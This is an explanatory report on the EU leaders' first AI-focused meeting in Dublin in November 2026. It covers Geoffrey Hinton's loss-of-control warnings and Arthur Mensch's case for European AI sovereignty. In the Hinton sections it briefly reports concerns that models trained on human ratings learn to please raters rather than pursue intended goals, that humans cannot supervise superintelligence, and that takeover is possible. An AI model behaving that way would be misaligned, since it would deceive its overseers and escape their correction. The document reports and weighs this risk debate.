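# Arthur Mensch and Geoffrey Hinton's briefing to EU leaders in Dublin, 13 November 2026

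## What was the Dublin meeting of 13 November 2026?

On Friday 13 November 2026, the heads of state or government of the 27 European Union countries met at the Convention Centre Dublin to discuss artificial intelligence (AI). It was their first discussion devoted to the subject. António Costa, the president of the European Council, chaired the meeting and the Irish prime minister, Micheál Martin, hosted it, according to *EU leaders meet in Dublin to discuss AI, Ukraine peace talks* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Two outsiders joined the leaders: Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral, a French company that builds AI models, and Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist and Nobel laureate who warns that people may lose control of AI.

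The meeting took place behind closed doors, but Mensch and Hinton clearly took part. Euronews' *EU leaders discuss how to boost Europe's AI industry while tackling risks* (2026), published at 15:24 Brussels time that day, used the past tense to report that they had joined the leaders in discussing how Europe can build an AI industry and still develop the technology responsibly.

### What the leaders could and could not decide

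The European Council consists of the 27 national leaders, its president and the president of the European Commission. It sets the EU's political direction, but Article 15 of the Treaty on European Union gives it no power to legislate. The Commission, which Ursula von der Leyen leads, proposes laws and enforces many of them, including the rules for general-purpose AI. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU then amend and pass the proposals. The Council of the EU is made up of national ministers and is separate from the European Council.

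Ireland held the six-month rotating presidency of the Council of the EU in the second half of 2026. The presidency chairs most meetings of ministers, but Costa chairs meetings of the leaders, so Ireland's role was smaller than the location suggests. The Irish presidency's *Informal meeting of EU Heads of State or Government* lists the Department of the Taoiseach, the Irish prime minister's office, as the day's organiser.

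The Dublin meeting was an informal meeting of the European Council, a format the Irish presidency described as one for "open political discussion and strategic reflection". Only formal meetings adopt conclusions, a text that all 27 governments agree line by line and that the Commission and the ministers take as their brief. So the leaders could not pass or amend a law that day, or commit EU money to data centres. They could agree on a direction, ask the Commission for proposals and set a date to return to the subject.

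An informal meeting can still influence policy. Costa (2026), in *Informal EU leaders' retreat of 12 February 2026*, recalled an "informal brainstorming" on defence the year before, which he said gave European defence "a strong boost", and asked for "the same political impulse" on competitiveness. Costa chairs these meetings, so his assessment may be too favourable, but it shows what he thinks they are for. Any effect Mensch and Hinton had would mostly appear later, in what the Commission proposes and what governments agree to pay for.

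### The invitation and the agenda

Costa had been planning an AI debate since at least July. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект уперше стане окремою темою саміту лідерів ЄС* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of reporting by Politico, gave three possible dates: 15 October, 13 November and 17 December. It added that the leaders had rarely discussed digital questions before, and then mostly as part of wider debates about the economy. New models that could find and exploit flaws in software had turned AI into a matter of national security. Semafor's *EU leaders to discuss AI later this year*, which drew on the same Politico reporting, likewise described a shift in how AI was seen, from a regulatory question to one of security and geopolitical influence.

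Europe's dependence on American suppliers had also become clear. In June, Washington cut off all foreign countries from the US company Anthropic's most powerful models for two weeks. Hürriyet Daily News' *EU leaders to discuss AI at summit next week* (2026) gave this as the background to European unease.

Costa (2026), in *Informal meeting of Heads of State or Government of 13 November 2026*, formally invited the 27 ten days before the meeting, in a letter dated 3 November on the Council's website. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit*, quoted Costa as writing that "a first dedicated discussion, at leaders' level, is now needed". The Brussels Times' *EU leaders to meet in Dublin for AI summit next week* (2026), produced with the Belgian news agency Belga, has "now necessary", which means the same, perhaps because the sentence was translated into another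 language and back. Its longer quotation also includes Costa's reason, the rapid pace of AI development, and his two themes: the opportunities AI offers and its "transformative impact on our economies and societies".

Costa was more specific that evening on the social network X, where he wrote that the focus would be how the EU could "strengthen its competitiveness and AI sovereignty" and contribute to international cooperation on governing AI. AI sovereignty means the ability of a country or bloc to build and run AI without depending on foreign suppliers. Costa put industry first in his post, and Stanciuc also called the agenda "competitiveness first" in a preview on the morning of the meeting.

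A briefing paper for the leaders, which the Council calls a steering note, had the same emphasis, according to EconoTimes' *EU Leaders Debate Funding to Build Europe's AI Capacity in Dublin* (2026). EconoTimes is a minor financial news site that seems to have worked from the Council's documents rather than from Dublin, so its account is not conclusive. By that account, the note listed what Europe buys from providers based elsewhere: computing power, cloud services, chips, software and advanced models. It tied stronger European capacity to public and private investment, new infrastructure and affordable clean energy. A follow-up, EconoTimes' *EU Leaders Put Investment and AI Value Chains at Center* (2026), adds that, according to the note, European investors had not matched some of the large, high-risk investments that AI requires, and capital from outside the EU often filled the gap.

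Each guest suited one half of this agenda. Xinhua reported beforehand that the leaders would discuss Europe's position in the global AI landscape with Mensch, and AI safety, cybersecurity, employment and the wider impact on society with Hinton. It is unclear how strictly the discussion kept to that division. EconoTimes describes a single conversation with both men that covered children's rights, democratic processes, labour markets, market concentration and cybersecurity.

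### Some terms

An AI model of the kind Mistral sells consists largely of numbers called weights, often many billions of them. In training, a program repeatedly compares the model's output with a target and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The final weights determine what the model does, and anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run it. Compute is the processing power used to train and run models, and most of it comes from specialised chips in large data centres. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and it may be well behind the frontier a year later.

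Many companies keep the weights of their best models on servers they control and sell access over the internet. The company, or a government with power over it, can withdraw that access, as European users found in June. Anyone may download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, and nobody can withdraw a downloaded copy. This may reassure a government worried about dependence on foreign suppliers and alarm someone worried about misuse.

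Superintelligence means AI that exceeds the best human experts in nearly every field. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or shut down an AI system that acts against their wishes. Hinton's warnings connect the two, although a system could be hard to stop without being superintelligent.

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, bans a few uses outright, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and sets requirements for systems in sensitive areas such as hiring. Makers of general-purpose models must document how their models work and publish a summary of the training material. If a model has what the Act calls systemic risk, its maker must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents to the authorities. The law presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, using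 the amount of compute as a rough measure of capability.

### Four events in five weeks

Much of the press called the meeting of 13 November an "AI summit", but Dublin had hosted another AI summit a month earlier, and a third followed in Brussels four days later. A large diplomatic gathering also filled the same building the day before the leaders met.

| Date (2026) | Event | Place | Organiser | Participants or purpose |
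|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 October | International AI Summit | RDS, Dublin | Irish Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment | Ministers, company heads, investors and academics |
| 12 November | European Political Community, ninth meeting | Convention Centre Dublin | Department of the Taoiseach | About 50 leaders from across Europe |
| 13 November | Informal meeting of EU leaders | Convention Centre Dublin | Department of the Taoiseach; Costa in the chair | The 27 leaders and von der Leyen, with Mensch and Hinton as guests |
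| 17 November | Apply AI Summit | Brussels | European Commission | Putting AI to use in companies and public services |

The October summit opened European AI Innovation Month, a programme of events that the Irish government ran with the Commission and that ended in Brussels on 17 November (Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment, *Harnessing AI*, 2026). The summit was mainly commercial. The Irish Presidency of the Council of the EU's *International AI Summit* advertised keynotes and panels on applied AI and infrastructure, under the theme "Harnessing AI to Revolutionise Europe's Competitiveness".

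Speakers at the Dublin summit a month before the leaders' discussion with Hinton also talked about AI's dangers, so the two meetings are easy to confuse. The Irish Times' *Tech leaders outline AI dangers and opportunities at Dublin summit* (2026) reports that a co-founder of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, described recent incidents as "early warning shots" of the technology's potential for harm. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for tech sovereignty, said at the summit that hacking and so-called rogue AI undermine trust.

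The European Political Community is a different kind of body, which brings together leaders from across the continent, including many from outside the EU, for informal talks. The Irish Presidency of the Council of the EU's *Meeting of the European Political Community (EPC)* gives the Community's aims as security, stability and prosperity. The Community is relevant here because of who was in Dublin for its meeting.

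### How Ukraine came onto the agenda

The Council's one-line description of the invitation letter on 3 November mentioned only artificial intelligence. By 13 November, the European Council's *Informal meeting of heads of state or government* (2026) listed the subjects as "AI and support for Ukraine".

Volodymyr Zelenskyy, Ukraine's president, had come to Dublin for the European Political Community. The American envoys Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner then flew in to see him, straight from talks with Vladimir Putin in Moscow, and Ukraine was then added to the leaders' programme, Stanciuc reported. The leaders also had to settle their own argument over who should speak for Europe in the peace negotiations. Euronews' *Ukraine envoy row hijacks EU leaders' first AI summit* (2026), published at seven that morning, predicted that the row would dominate the day.

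In the afternoon Costa said that a team of the EU institutions and five countries (Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Poland) would represent Europe, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). EconoTimes noted that the Council's account called the line-up a proposal, and an informal meeting can do little more than propose. The question of Ukraine's financing went to a European Council meeting on 26 and 27 November.

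It is less clear how much of the day went to AI. Xinhua led its roundup with AI and called Ukraine "another focus", while Euronews had predicted the reverse. Neither Xinhua nor EconoTimes gave a figure for the time spent on AI. Euronews published its forecast some hours before the meeting, so it cannot show that the row crowded AI out. It seems safe to say that the leaders Mensch and Hinton briefed also had a war to discuss that day.

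### Four kinds of evidence

EconoTimes describes two documents, the steering note and a summary of the meeting, and mentions no transcript, recording or slides. By its account, both documents list subjects without attributing arguments to either guest. Anyone who wants to know what Mensch and Hinton told the leaders therefore has to work from four kinds of evidence, and a headline that begins "Hinton told EU leaders" may be based on any of them.

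Only accounts from people who were in the room, or from journalists who spoke to them, bear directly on what the leaders heard. These accounts tend to be short, and whoever passes them on chooses what to repeat, sometimes with a policy of their own to promote.

Quotations from remarks to reporters on the day are often exact, because someone recorded them. But both guests and politicians may be blunter or more careful in public than in a meeting with 27 heads of government. When Costa said after the meeting that "without trust, AI strategy cannot succeed", he was giving his own view, and tracing it to Hinton would take further evidence.

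Announcements made before the meeting describe what was planned. They include Xinhua's line about Hinton joining a discussion of employment and any preview in which a speaker says what he intends to tell the leaders. Meetings often go as planned, but a peace negotiation was added to this programme at short notice, so it isn't safe to assume the rest went as announced.

The two men's long-held public positions are by far the most plentiful kind of evidence, since both have argued their cases for years in interviews, speeches and testimony. These positions help to make sense of a brief report from the room, and they allow a fair test of each man's argument that doesn't depend on what he had time to say in one session. But they are weak evidence about the session itself, because a guest with limited time leaves out most of his views, and an old interview can't show which ones he raised.

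## What did Geoffrey Hinton tell the leaders?

Hinton probably told the leaders that AI may surpass people much sooner than he used to expect, and that nobody yet knows how to keep it under control once it does. He made the first point publicly two days before the meeting and argued the second in Toronto the same week. English-language coverage seems to contain no account from inside the room confirming either point. The best-known phrase from the day, that humanity could be "toast", may come from remarks to reporters.

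### Toronto, 9 to 11 November

Hinton began the week at the Hinton Lectures, a series of public talks on AI safety that he hosts in Toronto. The programme in the AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026* lists him twice. On Monday 9 November he introduced the lecturer, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI. On Wednesday 11 November he closed the series with an on-stage conversation and a few audience questions.

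That Wednesday, Hinton said he used to warn of AI surpassing people within ten years, but now hears it might take 18 months. He said he would tell government leaders this on Friday, almost certainly meaning the EU leaders he met in Dublin that day. The remark spread more widely through ZeroHedge, a US financial blog that is a poor source on its own. Hinton most likely made it at the closing event, which was held that Wednesday. The foundation has put a recording online, so anyone can check the wording.

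Hinton was passing on the 18-month figure as a possibility he had heard, and it is unclear from whom. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that Christiano had opened the lectures by putting the chance of an AI takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues at full speed, but a takeover is a different event and the 18-month figure is not Christiano's. It is also unclear what Hinton meant by surpassing people, since AI could become better than most people at most mental work some time before it reaches superintelligence.

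Hinton has shortened his estimate before. When he left Google in May 2023, he said he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away, or even further. Soon afterwards he estimated 5 to 20 years. The ten-year warning is within that range, and 18 months is well below it.

The difference matters to the leaders because new EU money and laws take time. Ten years from the meeting is late 2036, while 18 months is May 2028. Costa said after the meeting that the EU's next long-term budget would play a decisive role in building up European AI, Xinhua reported. That budget only starts in January 2028. The AI Act took more than three years to get from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to its entry into force in August 2024. A leader who took the 18-month figure seriously would have to rely mostly on laws and money the EU already has.

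Hinton's other remarks in Toronto explain why a short timetable alarms him. According to Field (2026), in the Forbes Australia article *‘Sock puppets’*, he told the audience that throughout his career he and his colleagues had assumed it would be good if neural networks became more intelligent than people. He now thinks that superintelligence is closer than he ever believed, and that people do not know how to make sure it stays under control. Field wrongly calls the lectures inaugural, but the article quotes Hinton directly several times.

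In those quotations, Hinton treats intelligence as separate from wanting what people want. Developers try to build models that have both by using reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Christiano helped to invent. People rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give answers that get high ratings. Hinton objected that a model can learn to produce answers people like without pursuing the goals they intended.

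He also doubted that people could supervise something much cleverer than themselves. He compared it to asking "a five-year-old child to supervise an extremely tough adult", and said there are few examples in nature of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one. The comparison with the child is short enough for even a very brief talk, so the leaders may well have heard it too, but that is a guess.

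### Dublin, 13 November

Hinton warned that humanity could be "toast" if people cannot control AI, according to the full headline of *‘Godfather of AI’ warns humanity could be ‘toast’* (Burne, 2026). The Irish Examiner published the article at six the next morning. According to its subheading, he also urged caution over "runaway AI" while EU leaders debated regulation, global governance and the technology's growing influence.

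Neither line shows that Hinton gave the warning in the meeting itself. Journalists usually get a guest's exact words from an interview or a press conference, so it seems more likely that he said it to the press, though someone who attended could have passed on one vivid word. For now, it is safer to treat "toast" as something Hinton said around the time of the meeting than as something he told the 27 leaders. He was also describing what could happen if people fail to control AI, and the headline gives no odds that they will fail.

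Hinton probably gave the leaders the 18-month figure, though this is also unconfirmed. He had said two days earlier that he would, and Xinhua listed AI safety among his subjects that day.

Less is known about what Hinton said on his other subjects, such as employment and cybersecurity, because no quotation from Dublin on either seems to have been published. He has often warned elsewhere that AI will replace people in routine office work and help criminals carry out cyberattacks.

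### The session in Washington two months earlier

Hinton had given politicians a similar warning that autumn. On 16 September 2026 he took part in a closed session at the US Congress, and afterwards he said there was perhaps a year left to set limits.

Hinton's September figure of a year was the time left for governments to act, while his November figure of 18 months was the time until AI might surpass people, so the longer figure doesn't imply that he had become more relaxed. Counted from the days he spoke, the first period ends in September 2027 and the second in May 2028. This order makes sense because governments would need to have limits in place before the systems they want to limit exist. Both figures are loose, so Hinton may never have done this calculation.

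In the parts of the two messages that he made public, Hinton gave politicians in Washington a deadline but announced only a forecast for Dublin. The EU leaders would still have had to work out what to do about it and by when. They also had less power to act on it. Congress can pass binding laws for the American companies that build most frontier models. The 27 leaders could not pass laws that day, although the AI Act already applies to companies from anywhere that sell their models in the EU.

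Hinton talked publicly about his warning after the closed session in Washington. If he did the same in Dublin, the Irish Examiner could have got the "toast" remark without a leak from the room.

### What Hinton has asked governments to do

No specific request that Hinton made to governments in Dublin seems to have been reported. He has made many elsewhere, and the requests below all come from those other occasions. His advocacy began in earnest in 2023, according to the University of Toronto's *What happens when AI is smarter than us?* (2026), which announced a US$700,000 gift from the Good Ventures foundation in January 2026 to support his safety work.

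| Request | Occasion |
|---|---|
| Treat the risk of human extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war | One-sentence public statement, May 2023 |
| Spend at least a third of AI research budgets, public and corporate, on safety and ethical use | Article in the journal *Science* with Yoshua Bengio and others, May 2024 |
| Make developers of the largest models guard against catastrophic harm | Letter supporting the Californian bill SB 1047, August 2024 |
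| Link safety institutes in different countries, so that they can work together on AI that does not want to take control | Speech in Shanghai, July 2025 |
| Prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it | Public statement, October 2025 |

The EU's AI Act already requires makers of models with systemic risk to do much of what the Californian bill, which the state's governor vetoed, would have required. Hinton could have asked the leaders to enforce these duties strictly or to extend them.

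Funding safety research would probably be the easiest request for the leaders to take up, since they were about to negotiate a seven-year budget. But a third is a very large share. The *Science* article asked for it from technology companies as well as public funders, and most spending on frontier models is by American companies that the EU does not fund.

The proposal for linked institutes fits best with Costa's stated wish for international cooperation. Hinton argued in Shanghai that governments have opposing interests on many AI questions, such as cyberattacks and weapons, but that none of them wants AI to take control away from people. He compared this with the United States and the Soviet Union working together during the Cold War to avoid a nuclear war. He suggested that countries could share methods for making AI benevolent without sharing what makes their best models intelligent.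 This would work only if the two kinds of knowledge can be separated, which isn't certain. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, began as safety research but also made chatbots much more useful.

A ban on superintelligence would go well beyond the AI Act, and asking for one would be awkward at a meeting about making Europe more competitive in AI. If Hinton had asked 27 heads of government for a ban, it would have been an obvious headline. No such headline appeared, which is slight evidence that he did not ask, or at least that nobody told the press.

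### How the leaders reacted

None of the 27 leaders seems to have publicly described how the group reacted to Hinton's warning, at least in English-language coverage. Leaders often brief their national press in their own languages, so an account may exist elsewhere.

The leaders' remarks after the meeting are only indirect evidence of what Hinton told them. Xinhua reported that Costa stressed supervision and international cooperation, and said the EU would return to the subject in February 2027, when three of Hinton's 18 months would have passed. This fits Hinton's concerns, but Costa had named cooperation on governing AI as a theme before the meeting, so it is not a sign that Hinton changed Costa's mind. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, posted about investment, faster decisions, and computing power and customers for European AI companies, which is much closer to what Mensch was there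 to discuss.

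## What did Arthur Mensch tell the leaders?

Mensch urged the EU's leaders to act immediately so that Europe can stay in the AI race with the United States and China. He said Europe has all the technology and talent it needs to lead, and now needs speed, money and strong coordination between member states. He added that decisions made in the next two years would shape the industry for the next ten, and that the choice was still Europe's for the moment. The Chinese news site Guancha reported these remarks early the next morning in *“中美搁那争呢，咱欧洲也得入局”* (2026).

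Mensch may not have said this in the meeting itself. Guancha presents the remarks as addressed to the leaders, but in one of them Mensch explains why "we" are calling on European leaders to act, which sounds more like a statement to the press. Guancha also names no original source and gives the remarks in Chinese translation, so his exact words aren't available there. French newspapers and news agencies may have fuller accounts. The evidence is still a little better than for Hinton's 18-month figure.

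In his reported remarks, Mensch named no sum of money or law and made no specific request. He had made many such requests over the previous year and a half, but it is unknown whether he repeated any to the leaders. The rest of his case, set out below, comes from other occasions.

Mensch had given a two-year deadline before. On 12 May 2026 he testified to a French National Assembly inquiry into digital sovereignty. According to French Tech Journal's *Mistral AI CEO Mensch to French Lawmakers*, he argued that the next 24 months would decide whether Europe keeps a meaningful share of the value AI creates or spends the next decade as a customer of American and Chinese suppliers. That put the deadline in May 2028, but by the Dublin briefing it had moved to November 2028, so "two years" probably means "soon" rather than a calculated date.

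### Why Mensch thinks Europe needs its own models

Mensch starts from the claim that AI will become an input to the whole economy. "We're turning electricity into intelligence," he told the French inquiry, according to Paperjam's *Luxembourg held up as an example by Arthur Mensch*. The article summarised his view as being that AI is no longer one sector of digital technology but digital technology itself. If he is right, buying AI will be less like buying office software and more like buying energy, which every company needs and pays for continuously.

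Mensch made his argument about who receives those payments most fully in "Build or surrender", an essay he posted on LinkedIn on 15 October 2026. He wrote that Europe left the internet's main services to American companies and now pays American cloud and software providers more than €260 billion a year, as reported in *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). On a talk show five days later, he said that Europe would get "leftovers" if it stopped building frontier models, and that applications built on American or Chinese models would give it a "big trade balance problem".

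A company that builds an application on someone else's model usually pays the model's owner according to use, so the owner receives more money as the model does more work. Jarek Kutylowski, the chief executive of the translation company DeepL, gave the example of software engineering, where companies now spend part of their budgets on AI models instead of engineers' salaries. When the engineer worked in Europe and the model is American, that money leaves Europe.

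The €260 billion covers cloud services and software in general, so it measures an existing dependence and doesn't forecast what AI will cost. Many European companies also presumably earned more with these services than they paid for them. The figure shows how large such a bill can become, but not that Europe would have been richer if it had built everything itself. Mensch went much further, writing that giving up on frontier models would lock Europe into economic dependence "unprecedented in the history of civilizations", which is hard to take literally given the history of colonial empires.

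Mensch also worries about control. He argued in the essay that whoever owns a closed model decides its price, what customers may use it for and which versions stay available. The American cut-off in June is the best evidence for this. *造，还是投降？欧洲的AI路在何方？* (2026), a commentary on the essay published by the Chinese business site Huxiu, dates the start of the cut-off to 12 June and puts its length at 18 days, slightly longer than the two weeks in other reports. The commentary mixes Mensch's arguments with its author's own, so the example may not be his.

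Europe could protect itself against a cut-off more cheaply by downloading open-weight models from abroad. One reply, from Huxiu's commentary, is that someone else would still decide how good the next version is and what licence it carries, and that Europe's best open options increasingly come from China. Users would therefore keep the model they had downloaded but could still fall behind.

Mensch concludes that Europe must train frontier models itself, in data centres that Europeans control. He called leaving this to the United States and China "a fundamental mistake". Huxiu's commentary adds another reason, which is that frontier laboratories attract researchers and produce founders of new companies, while the skill of training large models stays at the laboratories' headquarters. Mensch also considers the goal within reach, and on 9 October he claimed that Mistral would catch up with the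 American giants within a few months, according to Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026).

Mensch wants public bodies and large companies to provide demand by buying European. A model company needs customers to finance its next model, and a data-centre builder can borrow more easily with buyers already signed up. At the May hearing, he said Europe's main weaknesses included its failure to use public purchasing as an industrial weapon, too little investment, administrative obstacles and a lag in energy, according to Szczepanski's article *AI* (2026) for the French site Electron Libre.

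This last step is probably the most open to challenge. If a European model is worse or more expensive than an American one, a hospital or ministry that has to prefer it loses out, while Europe as a whole benefits from the independence. Governments often accept this kind of trade-off in defence. Whether they should for AI depends on how large the quality gap is and how likely another cut-off is, and Mensch has a commercial interest in how both questions are answered.

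### What Mistral has asked for

Most of Mensch's concrete requests are in *European AI: A playbook to own it*, a Mistral AI policy paper with 22 measures and a foreword by Mensch. The paper has no date, but it cites Eurostat figures released on 11 December 2025, so Mistral must have finished it after that. The table gives the main requests.

| Subject | What Mistral proposes |
|---|---|
| Public purchasing | A preference for European-controlled suppliers in strategic sectors; at least €20 million a year for European AI tools in the EU's own institutions |
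| Compute | Long-term government commitments to buy computing capacity from European providers; a 20% tax credit for businesses that use certified European AI infrastructure, and 30% for small firms and strategic sectors |
| Energy | Priority for high-density AI data centres in energy planning, with faster permits and grid connections |
| Capital | A "passport" that lets a company raise money in every member state without refiling its documents; rules that make it easier for insurers and pension funds to invest in AI |
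| Hiring from abroad | An "AI Blue Card", a four-year work and residence permit valid across the EU and processed in 15 working days, with a €1,000 fee for the employer |
| Research | A fund for 500 PhDs a year by 2030, shared between universities and companies, with €100 million a year from EU programmes |
| Company rules | One EU register whose filings count in every member state; a right to a basic business bank account; tax on employees' stock options only when they sell |
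| Copyright | A levy on AI providers' revenue, in return for protection from liability for training on material accessible on the web |
| Data | Compute credits or a 30% tax credit for companies that share datasets |

The purchasing preference would matter most to Mistral's sales. European public bodies spend about €2 trillion a year, according to the paper, and award more than half of their tenders on lowest price. Under the proposal, a supplier would count as European only if it has its seat and does a substantial part of its work in the EU, and if Europeans control its strategic decisions. An American company with a subsidiary in Dublin would not qualify. Public bodies could still buy from other suppliers if there is no suitable European alternative, the need is urgent or their systems have to work together. Much would depend on who decides what is "suitable", because the preference would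 change very little if that exception is read loosely, but ministries would have to accept weaker products under a strict reading.

Mistral would go further for computing infrastructure. Companies using more than a certain amount of compute to train models in the EU would have to use only certified infrastructure from providers established there, particularly for the public sector and critical uses. The paper doesn't specify the amount. It also proposes that only data centres supplying at least 100 kilowatts to each rack, or cabinet of servers, should qualify for public support as AI infrastructure. Older data centres built for ordinary cloud services supply much less. The requirement is partly technical, since training chips draw a lot of power and work best packed closely together, but Mistral also sells computing capacity and would gain from rules that favour such high-power data centres.

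Mistral also wants regulators to reduce the capital that insurers must hold against AI investments. European insurers and pension funds put less than 1% of their assets into AI and other advanced technology, according to the paper, compared with 5–10% in the United States. Insurers have to keep capital in reserve against risky investments, and Mistral puts this requirement at 30–50% for funds focused on AI, so an insurer that invests €100 million might have to set aside another €30–50 million. Mistral proposes counting more AI investments as "long-term equity", a category with lighter requirements, without reopening the underlying law, Solvency II. That would release money, but the reserves exist because such investments can fail, and policyholders would carry more of that risk.

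EU copyright law lets companies copy works that are lawfully accessible online for data mining, including AI training, unless the owner has opted out, though the details are disputed. Mistral proposes that every commercial provider of AI models in Europe, including foreign ones, pay a share of its revenue into a European fund for new creative work and the cultural sector. In exchange, providers would not be liable for training on material accessible on the web. Licensing deals could continue. The paper gives no rate for the levy, so neither its cost to Mistral nor its value to artists can be estimated. Writers and musicians might also object that the fund would support new work instead of paying the people whose work the companies had already used.

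Some of the paper's smaller figures are less reliable than they appear. It says 12% of small and medium-sized EU companies use AI, compared with 25% in the United States, but the European number comes from the EU's statistics office and the American one from a separate survey of small businesses, so the two may not measure the same thing. Mistral models its PhD fund on a French scheme that finances 1,550 theses for €63.3 million a year, but its own version would cost considerably more per thesis, and Mistral does not explain why.

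One proposal would add to the rules by requiring AI providers with more than €500 million in annual revenue to publish independently checked assessments of their carbon emissions, water use and consumption of raw materials before they could win public contracts. Mistral itself would probably have to comply, since Paperjam reported that it was aiming for €1 billion in revenue by the end of 2026.

### Joint appeals with other companies

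Mensch has also lobbied alongside much larger companies. In July 2025, executives from 46 companies, including Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year pause on AI Act rules, according to an Agence France-Presse report carried by SpaceDaily. In late April 2026, he met von der Leyen with the heads of Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the telecoms company Ericsson. The executives asked for fewer rules, easier mergers and a completed single market, according to The Next Web's *Europe’s biggest tech CEOs have formed a standing lobby group*.

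In May, seven chief executives, including Faury and Fouquet, signed an opinion piece, *Europe’s tech creators’ wake-up call*, which called on policymakers to help European companies grow and to develop industrial uses of AI. They complained that Europe was still debating regulation more than three years after ChatGPT appeared, while others had moved on to using AI in robots and other machines. When Mensch shared the piece, he wrote that what Mistral and many others did "in the coming months" would affect Europe's prosperity and autonomy for decades, The Stack reported.

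These joint texts are weaker evidence of Mensch's own priorities than the essay or the playbook, because dozens of companies had to agree on them. For example, easier mergers are an old demand of the telecoms industry and are not among the playbook's 22 measures. Those measures do cover the single market at length. Mistral complains in the playbook that expanding from Berlin to Paris can feel more complex than entering the whole American market, and that chief executives have to travel for basic administrative tasks.

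### How the requests fit the Dublin agenda

On the morning of the meeting, Stanciuc summed up the agenda as "funding, red tape, and guardrails". Mensch's programme covers the first two thoroughly. The commitments to buy compute, the tax credits and the changes for pension funds are about funding. The single company register, the capital-raising passport and the fast visa are about red tape. So is a proposed online portal where companies could file their reports under the AI Act and the EU's data protection law together.

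The leaders were also a sensible audience for several of these requests. National governments control most taxes in the EU, so the Commission can't introduce a tax credit or a new rule for stock options without their agreement. National and local authorities also do most public buying. This may be why Mensch asked for coordination between member states as well as money, but he may equally have meant coordination on the single market or the gigafactories.

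Mistral proposes less on guardrails. It wants clearer thresholds for which general-purpose models count as having systemic risk, and official sandboxes where developers can test such models under supervision. It also wants new rules to apply only once the standards and guidance that explain them are ready. These changes would make existing duties clearer or easier to meet, but none would add a new protection against dangerous AI.

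The overlap with the agenda doesn't show that Mensch shaped it. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, made many of the same complaints about investment and fragmented markets in his 2024 report to the Commission on European competitiveness. Mistral cites that report repeatedly, but Costa's staff could have drawn up a very similar list without reading anything by Mistral.

### What Mensch says about the risks of AI

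Mensch worries less than Hinton about people losing control of AI, but he does not deny that AI is risky. In the October interview he played down apocalyptic risks, Journal du Net reported. In late May he had said that "anguish" about AI was to be expected and that people would find efficient uses for the technology, according to RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster. He did not argue in either remark that people could control a system much cleverer than themselves.

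He talks more about the danger of depending on other people's AI. In the foreword to the playbook, he warned that without action, Europe risks surveillance, economic decline, strategic weakness and even the erosion of democratic freedoms. Elsewhere in the paper, Mistral describes human oversight and judgment as a practical necessity for AI systems, but the paper doesn't explain how people would maintain oversight of very capable models.

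These views lead him to want faster development. Guancha contrasted Mistral's position with that of Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who both called during 2026 for slower AI development. A slowdown only in Europe would complicate Mensch's plan, but one that also bound the leading American companies might help Mistral catch up, so commercial interest alone doesn't explain his opposition to slowing down.

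Mensch's reasoning is clearest on weapons. Pope Leo had criticised the use of AI in warfare that same week in May and called for international regulation. RTÉ reported that Mensch rejected the criticism, saying Europe could not ignore its adversaries' use of AI and needed its own tools to deter them.

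## Why were these two invited?

Costa does not seem to have explained publicly why he chose Mensch and Hinton, nor do the Commission or the Irish government. Judging by the programme and how he had run earlier meetings, he probably wanted one guest for each half of the agenda, an arrangement he had used at a meeting on competitiveness nine months earlier.

### What the organisers said

In the parts of his invitation that the press quoted, Costa explained why the leaders should discuss AI, but not why they should hear from Mensch and Hinton. The Brussels Times named both guests but reported no reason from Costa or his staff for inviting them.

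The best clue to why they were invited is the programme. According to eNCA's *EU leaders to hold first ever talks on AI in Dublin* (2026), a preview by the news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP), Mensch was to join the discussion of the economy and Hinton the one on society and security. Xinhua reported much the same split, so both agencies probably got it from EU officials.

Before the meeting, Estonia and Finland wrote that Europe should both develop advanced AI and govern it responsibly, eNCA reported. They also called for EU-level arrangements for responding to serious AI incidents. Inviting two guests with different concerns would suit leaders who wanted both development and governance.

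### How journalists read the pairing

Journalists offered their own explanations. Stanciuc called Mensch "the standard-bearer for European AI sovereignty" and Hinton "the field's most prominent worrier". AFP recalled Mistral's opposition to a slowdown and Hinton's part in the warnings that followed ChatGPT's release.

These descriptions make the two men sound like opponents in a debate, but Costa may not have intended one. EconoTimes described a single conversation, but if the two men spoke separately, neither had much chance to answer the other.

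### Outside guests at earlier meetings

Costa did give a reason for inviting Draghi and Enrico Letta, another former Italian prime minister, to a February 2026 retreat on competitiveness at Alden Biesen castle in Belgium. He wrote that they would share their visions of European competitiveness and how these had changed since their "two groundbreaking reports". Both reports came out in 2024, and Letta's was on the single market.

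The timetable in the same letter begins with an exchange with the president of the European Parliament at 10:30. The leaders would then discuss the geopolitical situation with Draghi and continue over lunch "at 27", apparently without him. Letta would open the afternoon with the single market. A last session at 27, ending by 18:30, would cover what the EU could do in response. Costa intended to use the discussions to prepare the formal European Council in March.

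A guest at this kind of meeting starts the discussion but does not help negotiate its outcome. The 27 leaders arrive with different briefings from their own civil servants, so it helps that they all hear the same introduction. An outsider can also criticise a country's policies more freely than another prime minister can. But time is short, since one round of the table takes 108 minutes if each leader speaks for only four.

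Costa has invited a guest with something to gain from the discussion before. At the defence retreat in February 2025, the leaders met Mark Rutte, NATO's secretary general, and Keir Starmer, then the British prime minister. Starmer wanted a closer security agreement with the EU.

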